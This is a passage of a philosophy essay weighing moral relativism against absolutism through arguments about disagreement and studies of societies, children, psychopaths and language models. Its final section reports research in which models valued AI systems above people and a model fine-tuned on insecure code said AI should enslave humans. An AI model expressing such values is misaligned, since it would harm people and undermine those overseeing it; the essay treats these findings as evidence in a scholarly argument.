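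Even if neither side had made a mistake in reasoning, relativism would not follow, because sceptics and error theorists can appeal to the same dispute. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends another possibility, that two people with all the relevant information and the same standards might disagree without either being at fault, although only one of them is right. Relativists also have to be careful about how much they infer from lasting disagreement, since philosophers have long disagreed about relativism too.

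Agreement isn't conclusive either. Some realists compare the way most people came to condemn slavery, after fierce debate, with the way scientists converge on a theory. But Mackie thought that people's moral views reflect how they live, so that they approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. If trade, schooling and law make ways of life more alike, moral opinions should become more alike too, whether or not any of them are true.

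### The hidden error

The acceptance claim is easy to refute in principle, but an absolutist can always say that the agent who rejects a demand has made an undiscovered error. It may be impossible to show that an agent has made no error. Smyth (2019) points out in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* that if the right act is the one with the best consequences, a fully informed agent would have to know what each act leads to until the heat death of the universe.

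Smyth concludes that disagreement among real people is no evidence about what ideal reasoners would believe. That seems too strong. If a dispute narrows as the two sides learn more and reason more carefully, that is some evidence that ideal reasoners would resolve it, and if it stays just as wide, that is some evidence that they would not.

A second difficulty is that the charge of error can be too easy to establish. Wright proposed a test, called Cognitive Command, for whether a subject deals in facts in more than a minimal sense. A subject passes if we can know in advance that any disagreement in it that isn't due to vagueness involves a cognitive shortcoming in somebody. Timothy Williamson objected that every subject passes. If one person says that rhubarb is delicious and another that it is disgusting, they cannot both be right, so at least one has fallen short. Piazza (2005), in *Trivializing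 Cognitive Command*, reaches a similar result by arguing that people who disagree must also disagree about what the evidence supports, so one of them has misjudged it.

Wright (1994) replies in *Realism, Pure and Simple?* that this reasoning proves too much. People may call a shade on the border between red and purple by either name, but the same argument would show that if two people disagree about it, one of them must be in error, a conclusion nobody wants. Whether or not this reply succeeds, an error that we can attribute to somebody in every dispute, even one about rhubarb, doesn't explain why Caligula rejects morality.

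If "irrational" just means having the wrong values, calling Caligula irrational only restates the disagreement, as Smyth says. To make the charge informative, an absolutist has to identify the error in non-moral terms, as Harman did in his first premise.

Apparently factual words such as "human" can hide a moral judgement. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. Learning more biology would not have changed his mind, because his complaint was that Jews denied that Christ was the son of God, and they did deny it. He also addressed his argument to them, so he can hardly have believed that they were unable to reason.

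The absolutist should also say in advance what will happen when someone corrects the error. For example, philosophers often suggest that people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters crime. That explanation can be tested. If it is right, supporters who learn that the death penalty does not deter crime should change their minds, and opponents who learn that it does should change theirs. Smyth expects that most would not, because he thinks people often choose their factual arguments after they have reached a moral view. If 75% of moral beliefs came mainly from gut feeling, a figure he assumes for illustration, and two people who disagree were a random pair, both beliefs would come from gut feeling in about 56% of cases and both would come from factual beliefs in only about 6%.

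The claim that self-interest distorts moral beliefs can be tested. Enoch argues that if it is true, moral mistakes should tend to favour the people who make them. It would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had thought it acceptable. Disagreement should also be rarer in mathematics, where little is usually at stake, and more common in parts of economics where people's incomes depend on the answer. These predictions could have failed, so the explanation is not circular. But self-interest does not explain Caligula, who gives up his own comfort and safety to make others suffer.

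An error also has to affect one side more than the other. If self-interest distorts everybody's moral beliefs equally, an absolutist who appeals to it gives us as much reason to doubt her own beliefs as her opponent's. The two sides also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, which philosophers have not done. Some think emotion distorts moral judgement, while others think people cannot judge well without it. If Caligula feels no pity, the first group may regard him as unusually clear-headed and the second as impaired.

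Suppose an absolutist predicts that Caligula will stop enjoying cruelty once he has been in severe pain. If he breaks a leg and still enjoys cruelty afterwards, she has to give up this explanation of his behavior. She can propose another, but after enough failures it becomes unreasonable to insist that he must be making an error somewhere.

The absolutist may answer that some errors are undetectable. Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, discusses how influences such as culture or upbringing might lead people into systematic moral errors that they cannot detect. He argues that it can be rational to give one's own intuitions a weight that one does not give to other people's beliefs. This may entitle the absolutist to keep thinking that Caligula is wrong, but Caligula can trust his own intuitions in the same way.

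### Why independence matters

Neither agreement nor disagreement settles the matter, so we have to ask how likely each would be on the rival views. When we observe one of them, we should multiply the odds of the first view against the second by the observation's probability on the first view divided by its probability on the second. The numbers below are only illustrative. They compare the view of absolutists who make the acceptance claim with that of relativists who think shared ancestry explains why human moralities are alike.

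| Observation | Probability if absolutism is true | Probability if relativism is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human societies agree on a demand | 0.9 | 0.8 | About 1.1 |
| Human societies do not agree | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Independently evolved minds agree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Independently evolved minds do not agree | 0.1 | 0.9 | About 0.11 |

Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely would become only about 53% confident of absolutism after learning that human societies agree about morality, because both views predict that agreement. Learning that they disagree would instead lower her confidence to about 33%. If she learned that independently evolved minds agree, she would become 90% confident.

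Agreement or disagreement between unrelated minds is weaker evidence for or against absolutists who make only the authority claim. If they think that such minds are as likely to miss the moral truth as to find it, agreement gives a ratio of 5 instead of 9, and disagreement gives a ratio of about 0.56, which is only mild evidence against their view.

The number of independent observations also matters. If two alien species had each reached the demand independently, and each gave a ratio of 9, together they would give a ratio of 81. If one had taught it to the other, the second would add almost nothing. Human societies share ancestors and have borrowed from each other for thousands of years, so a hundred of them provide far less evidence than a hundred independent societies would. A computer that learned its values from human writing would not be independent of us either.

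Minds that have never been in contact may still agree for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Agents that meet repeatedly can benefit from returning favours whatever they care about, so species that evolved on different planets may all approve of reciprocity. If relativists expect this agreement with a probability of 0.8, the ratio falls back to about 1.1. Agreement on a moral demand that neither ancestry nor advantage explains would be better evidence. If Martians who could gain nothing from us concluded that they should spare us, that would be stronger evidence than honesty among any number of trading partners.

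### What each side predicts

| Evidence | Absolutists who claim acceptance | Absolutists who claim only authority | Relativists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid proof of morality from premises no agent can reject without error | There may well be one | There need not be one | Every attempt will include a premise that some agent can reject |
| Convergence under reflection | People converge wherever they start | Those who are able to see the moral truth converge | People converge only if they start close enough together |
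| Unrelated minds | They accept the same basic demands | They may or may not | They agree only where their needs or circumstances are similar |
| Amoral but competent agents | Each has an error that someone could identify | They can exist, and morality still binds them | They can exist, and agent relativists add that the demands they reject do not bind them |
| Intuitions about cases | Most people sense that cruelty is wrong for everyone | The same | People may sense this because they share a framework or an ancestry |

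A proof would be the most decisive evidence, since we could check it without finding any aliens. The failure of past attempts is weaker evidence, because mathematicians have sometimes taken centuries to prove a theorem. Absolutists who claim only that morality has authority make few predictions in the first four rows, so they have to rely more on intuitions.

### Whether intuitions are evidence about morality

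Some intuitions are evidence about what moral words mean, such as the intuition that people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth really disagree about what is good. That intuition does not show that anything is good by a standard that binds the people of both planets.

The same is true when psychologists ask people whether both sides of a moral dispute could be right. Someone who says only one could be right probably thinks of morality as objective. Some philosophers have counted such opinions as evidence for realism, but Harman can reply, as he did to Frankena, that what people presuppose when they use moral words may be false.

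Other intuitions are about right and wrong themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism describes objectivists who think they have better reason to believe that the Holocaust was objectively wrong than to believe any argument for relativism. This is a respectable position, because people often accept an argument's premises because of intuition too. Harman's claim that moral demands always supply reasons is one such premise.

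But most relativists also find it obvious that the Holocaust was wrong, so that conviction does not help us decide between the two views. A more useful intuition would be that the killers had a strong reason to stop, no matter what they cared about. Fewer people share that intuition, and Harman's students disagreed with one another about the Martians. If evolution would have led us to have this intuition whether or not it was true, as Street argues about our values in general, the ratio is again close to 1.

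An absolutist can claim that people have an ability to detect moral truth. William Tolhurst, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thought realists could use this claim to explain why a well-informed opponent who reasons just as well might still be wrong. But he warned that they would take on a heavy burden of justification, which they could meet only if a theory that included this ability explained more than its rivals. We trust eyesight partly because strangers who have never spoken to each other describe a tree in the same way. To support similar trust in moral intuition, an absolutist would need observers who agree about morality without having inherited or learned their views from a common source.

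## What studies of people and AI systems show

Researchers have tested some of the claims that relativists and absolutists make about human beings. They have compared moral judgments across societies, asked ordinary people whether both sides of a moral dispute could be right, and studied people who seem not to care about morality. Recently they have also begun to measure the preferences of AI systems. However, nobody has found observers whose moral views share no common source.

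### Seven rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's possessions.

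The researchers used an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen from six world regions to be representative and as independent of each other as possible. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and recorded whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 962 such judgments, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people who, according to one report, admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

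The researchers found approval of respect for property in 54 of the societies, helping relatives in 47, helping the group in 44, reciprocity in 43, deference in 35, bravery in 32 and dividing disputed goods in 9. Where a rule was missing, no paragraph mentioned it, which does not show that the society disagreed with it. The researchers also found more of the rules in societies that anthropologists had written more about.

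The seven categories are broad, however. Reciprocity included both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that demands blood revenge and one that condemns it could both count as approving of reciprocity. Respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least", which leaves open how people may treat strangers. The researchers also couldn't measure how strongly people held each value or how they settled conflicts between them. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Wong has this kind of difference in mind when he says that several moralities are true.

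The psychologist Paul Bloom praised the data in a published comment but doubted that cooperation explains all of morality. People everywhere have moral views about sex, for example, and those outraged by a man who has sex with a pig are not objecting to a failure to cooperate. Bloom also mentioned utilitarian friends who deny that family ties have special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. He asked whether such people count against the theory. They matter for Harman's argument because it is about individuals, and even a rule that every society endorses may have clear-headed opponents in each one.

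Curry and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the more extreme versions of moral relativism. That conclusion is fair if those versions claim that societies agree on nothing. But Harman's relativism allows for a few universal demands, and it predicts agreement on rules that benefit nearly everyone who keeps them.

### How much intentions matter

Societies that agree an act is wrong may still disagree about who deserves blame for it. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented the same stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers. The other two, Los Angeles and a rural community called Storozhnitsa, were Western.

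In the stories, someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took someone's bag or broke a food taboo. Some participants heard that the person acted deliberately or had a motive, while others heard that the person acted by accident or had a motive not to do it. All participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on the five-point scale were five times as high for a deliberate or motivated act as for one that was not. The odds were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for breaking the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but among the Himba of Namibia and on the Pacific island of Yasawa, intentions made no significant difference overall. In some societies, people judged even poisoning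 a well, which participants thought did the most harm, much the same whether or not it was an accident.

In a second set of stories, one person hit another for a reason that might excuse it. Virtually every society accepted self-defence as an excuse, as well as the need to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in the two Western societies but no excuse on Yasawa.

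An absolutist might attribute this variation to different factual beliefs. In parts of the Pacific, including the region around Yasawa, anthropologists have reported norms against speculating about other people's reasons. If islanders ignore intentions because they think nobody can know them, they may share our principles and disagree with us only about psychology. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the stories explicitly described some of the acts as accidents. Still, the study recorded people's first answers, so it cannot show that the disagreement would persist after reflection. It also averaged only about 32 participants per society, so the results for any one story in any one place rest on very few people.

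One result favours absolutists. In another story, a man hit a weak person to toughen him up and believed this was praiseworthy, although his community disagreed. No society in the study treated his belief as an excuse, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that at least a weak form of moral objectivism may be nearly universal. But the man belonged to the community whose standards he broke, so the result does not show how participants would judge an outsider raised with different standards. Harman can also accept participants' harsh ratings of the act and the punishment it deserved without granting that the man had a reason to stop.

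### Whether ordinary people think morality is objective

Philosophers have often claimed that ordinary people believe in objective moral truths. Pölzler and Wright object that philosophers have based this claim mostly on introspection or unsystematic observations in classrooms. The same criticism applies to Harman's dialogues about the Martians.

Psychologists have described moral disagreements to people and asked whether both sides could be right. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, John says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it is not. About 78% of participants thought one of them was right and the other wrong. The rest chose the answer that there was no absolute truth about it. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues asked children a similar question. All the 5- and 7-year-olds and 94% of the 9-year-olds said only one side could be right.

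Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, compared moral statements with statements about facts, social conventions and taste. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates said how far they agreed with 26 statements and whether each was true, false or an opinion. The students then learned that somebody else disagreed with them about some of these statements, and said whether that person must be mistaken. In the second experiment, 71 undergraduates and five seminary students instead said whether each statement could have a correct answer. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1, for people who saw only a difference of opinion, to 3, for people who thought the other person had missed a truth.

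| Kind of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

On average, then, the students treated ethics almost as objectively as science, but their answers varied widely between moral issues. In the second experiment, 83% thought that there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday was wrong, while only 22% thought so about abortion and 17% about assisted death. The students agreed about as firmly that anonymous donations are good as that robbery is bad, yet only about half thought there could be a correct answer about donations, so how strongly they felt doesn't fully explain the differences. Very few students gave the same kind of answer for all the moral statements.

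Heiphetz and Young (2016) similarly found that preschoolers and adults were both more likely to say that only one person could be right about a widely shared belief, such as one about mocking a poor classmate, than about a controversial one, such as whether small, kind lies are okay. The children were more likely than the adults to say that only one person could be right. But in the two studies in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), younger participants attributed less objectivity to ethical statements than older participants did.

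These questions do not quite measure belief in absolutism. In the first experiment by Goodwin and Darley, 86% of the students said a statement about driving on the left was true, while 61% said the same of the one about bank robbery. Presumably they did not think that objective moral facts determine the side of the road people should drive on. They knew the rule in the United States, where the instructions told them to imagine the events. People may likewise say there is a correct answer about robbery because they take a shared standard for granted.

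The researchers distinguish whether a moral belief is objectively true from whether it applies to everyone. For example, someone could think it objectively true that different cultures have different duties. She would score highly on their scale but could still be a relativist about which agents a duty binds.

### A classmate, a Mamilon and a Pentar

In most of this research, the people who disagreed seemed to come from the same society. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that this was why participants sounded like objectivists. They compare it to asking Americans whether January is a winter month. Americans will say that anyone who denies it is wrong, until they remember that January is a summer month in Australia.

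In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passerby. The students also read that one of their classmates thought the act was wrong and somebody else thought it was permissible. For roughly a third of the students, that other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture. The rest read about a Pentar, an extraterrestrial that has no interest in friendship or love and mainly wants to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

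The students then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. In the third study, 61 students in Charleston rated all three cases side by side.

| Who thinks the act is permissible | First study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, a fellow student | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The students in the third study saw that they were treating the three cases differently and did so anyway, which is important because people often correct an inconsistency when they notice it. The first study's pattern also appeared among 151 students in Singapore, though the effect was much weaker.

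Individual ratings varied widely in every condition, with a standard deviation of about two points on a seven-point scale. The averages near the middle of the scale therefore do not show that most students were undecided, or that nearly all of them became relativists about Pentars.

Two further studies tested whether the students would say the same about any disagreement with a Mamilon. When the Mamilon thought that Napoleon had flown into battle in a helicopter, or that pasta grows on trees, students at Duke University mostly agreed that someone must be wrong (average 5.5). The average was 3.3 when the disagreement was about a man who robs the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, or a woman who goes shopping instead of taking a friend's sick child to surgery. For another group, the researchers replaced "wrong" with "incorrect", in case people had understood "wrong" to mean "unreasonable".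 The difference between moral and factual disagreements remained.

The Pentars closely resemble the Pebblesorters, but the students were judging a Pentar's opinion about something a human had done, so their answers do not show whether people think morality binds such creatures. In the fourth study, Sarkissian and colleagues varied who did the killing and stabbing as well as who judged it. It made no overall difference whether the agent was American or Algerian, but the identity of the judge made a large difference. This fits appraiser relativism. Harman's claim is about agents, however, and none of the six studies tested whether people think a Pentar would act wrongly if it killed somebody, or would have any reason not to.

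### What the participants may have assumed

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) offer a simpler explanation of these results in *Folk Moral Objectivism*. A participant who reads that a Mamilon approves of a stabbing may assume that the Mamilon has misunderstood it, perhaps thinking that the victim consented as part of a ritual or was being punished for a crime. The classmate and the Mamilon would then be judging different acts, and both could be right even if morality is not relative.

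The researchers repeated the original experiment and added questions about how each judge understood the act. The answers supported their suspicion. They then changed the stories to remove this and other ambiguities, and in one study varied the alien's ability to understand the harm. Rates of objectivism were high even when the disagreement involved someone from a distant culture or an alien. Further studies supported the researchers' own hypothesis that people think a harmful act is objectively wrong if they see it as unjust.

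This is a serious problem for the claim that most people are relativists at heart. One could defend the earlier results on the grounds that a ritual requiring someone to rob the Red Cross is hard to imagine. But a Mamilon might not know what the Red Cross is, and participants may have allowed for that too. The safest conclusion is that people's answers depend heavily on what they think the distant judge believes.

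Older children's answers also depend on this distance. In *Children's developing metaethical judgments*, 136 children aged 4, 6 and 9 watched two parties disagree about a moral matter. The 9-year-olds were more likely to say that both could be right if the one who approved of the act was an extraterrestrial with different preferences and a different background. The younger children's answers showed no such difference.

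Researchers also disagree about what the questions measure. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo compared two of the main methods in an experiment reported in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*. Their review of earlier work found that answers vary considerably with the moral claim and with how researchers assess objectivism. Moss (2025) summarises the research as suggesting that people are pluralists who treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and who differ over which are which. If that is right, neither absolutists nor relativists can claim to defend the ordinary view of morality.

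### What philosophers think

The latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered the question on metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and about 13% gave another answer.

This result shows only what philosophers believe, and it is limited evidence about absolutism because a realist can deny, as Sinhababu does, that moral truths give everyone a reason to act. The survey had no question about whether morality gives every rational agent a strong reason to comply. The nearest question was about moral motivation, on which 41% favoured internalism and 39% externalism. A smaller group of 1,024 philosophers chose between theories of morality, but relativism was not a listed answer. Of this group,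 32% favoured naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. Naturalist realists and constructivists could be either absolutists or relativists in Harman's sense.

### People who know the rules and do not care

Of the people psychologists have studied, psychopaths most resemble Harman's calm professional killers. They tend to be callous, manipulative and remorseless, and many have normal intelligence. If they were indifferent because they did not understand what morality is, an absolutist could say that they reject moral demands only because of a mistake.

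Early evidence seemed to support this. Psychologists distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventional ones, such as the rule against talking in class. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it but that talking would not. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, James Blair (1995) asked such questions of ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals in England. The psychopaths did not draw the distinction, and they were less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

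But they said that breaking conventions would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. Blair had predicted the opposite error, that they would treat moral rules as conventions. He suggested that they might have been trying to show the staff how well they had learned the rules.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to sort a list of acts and told them how many were moral violations, so nobody could do well by condemning every act equally. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, although some components of the score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

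The later study was much larger and harder to game, so it considerably weakens the claim that psychopaths fail to grasp the distinction. It does not show that they make sincere moral judgments, because someone can sort acts by whether most people consider them moral violations, just as we can sort heaps by the Pebblesorters' standard. The test is also limited because, as Sousa and colleagues point out, someone may say an act would still be wrong in another culture and think of this as only her own opinion.

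Psychopaths are also poor examples of the ideally coherent eccentric. Clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly by impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals. A man who keeps going back to prison for crimes that gained him little is defeating his own purposes, so an absolutist can still point to a non-moral defect. But she would have to show that this defect explains his moral indifference, since many impulsive people are kind.

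### Preferences of language models

Researchers can question AI systems thousands of times and alter them at will. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave many language models pairs of possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and the preferences of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. In certain comparisons, models valued some people's lives more than others', or AI systems more than people.

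The first result is limited evidence that intelligent agents converge on the same morality, because these models were not independent. They learned from much the same human writing, and their developers used similar methods to make them helpful and inoffensive. A more capable model may just be better at picking up the attitudes in its training text. The models also converged on some attitudes that few absolutists would call moral knowledge. It is uncertain how stable the models' preferences are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that minor changes in the form of a question could change the cultural values that a model appeared to have.

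Relativists might prefer a result from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not warning the user. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

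So a small amount of training can greatly change the values that a capable model expresses, as one would expect if the orthogonality thesis is true. But the researchers adjusted the model directly instead of giving it new information and letting it reconsider its aims. Absolutists who think that agents converge when they reason well make no prediction about the effects of retraining. The change may also have drawn on human ideas about morality, since a model trained on a great deal of text about villains could learn to imitate one from a few thousand examples of betrayal.

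Both results have little bearing on what all rational agents would accept, because developers can make models agree or disagree by changing the text, examples and rewards that shape them. The results have even less bearing on what all conscious agents would accept, because nobody has established that these models feel anything.
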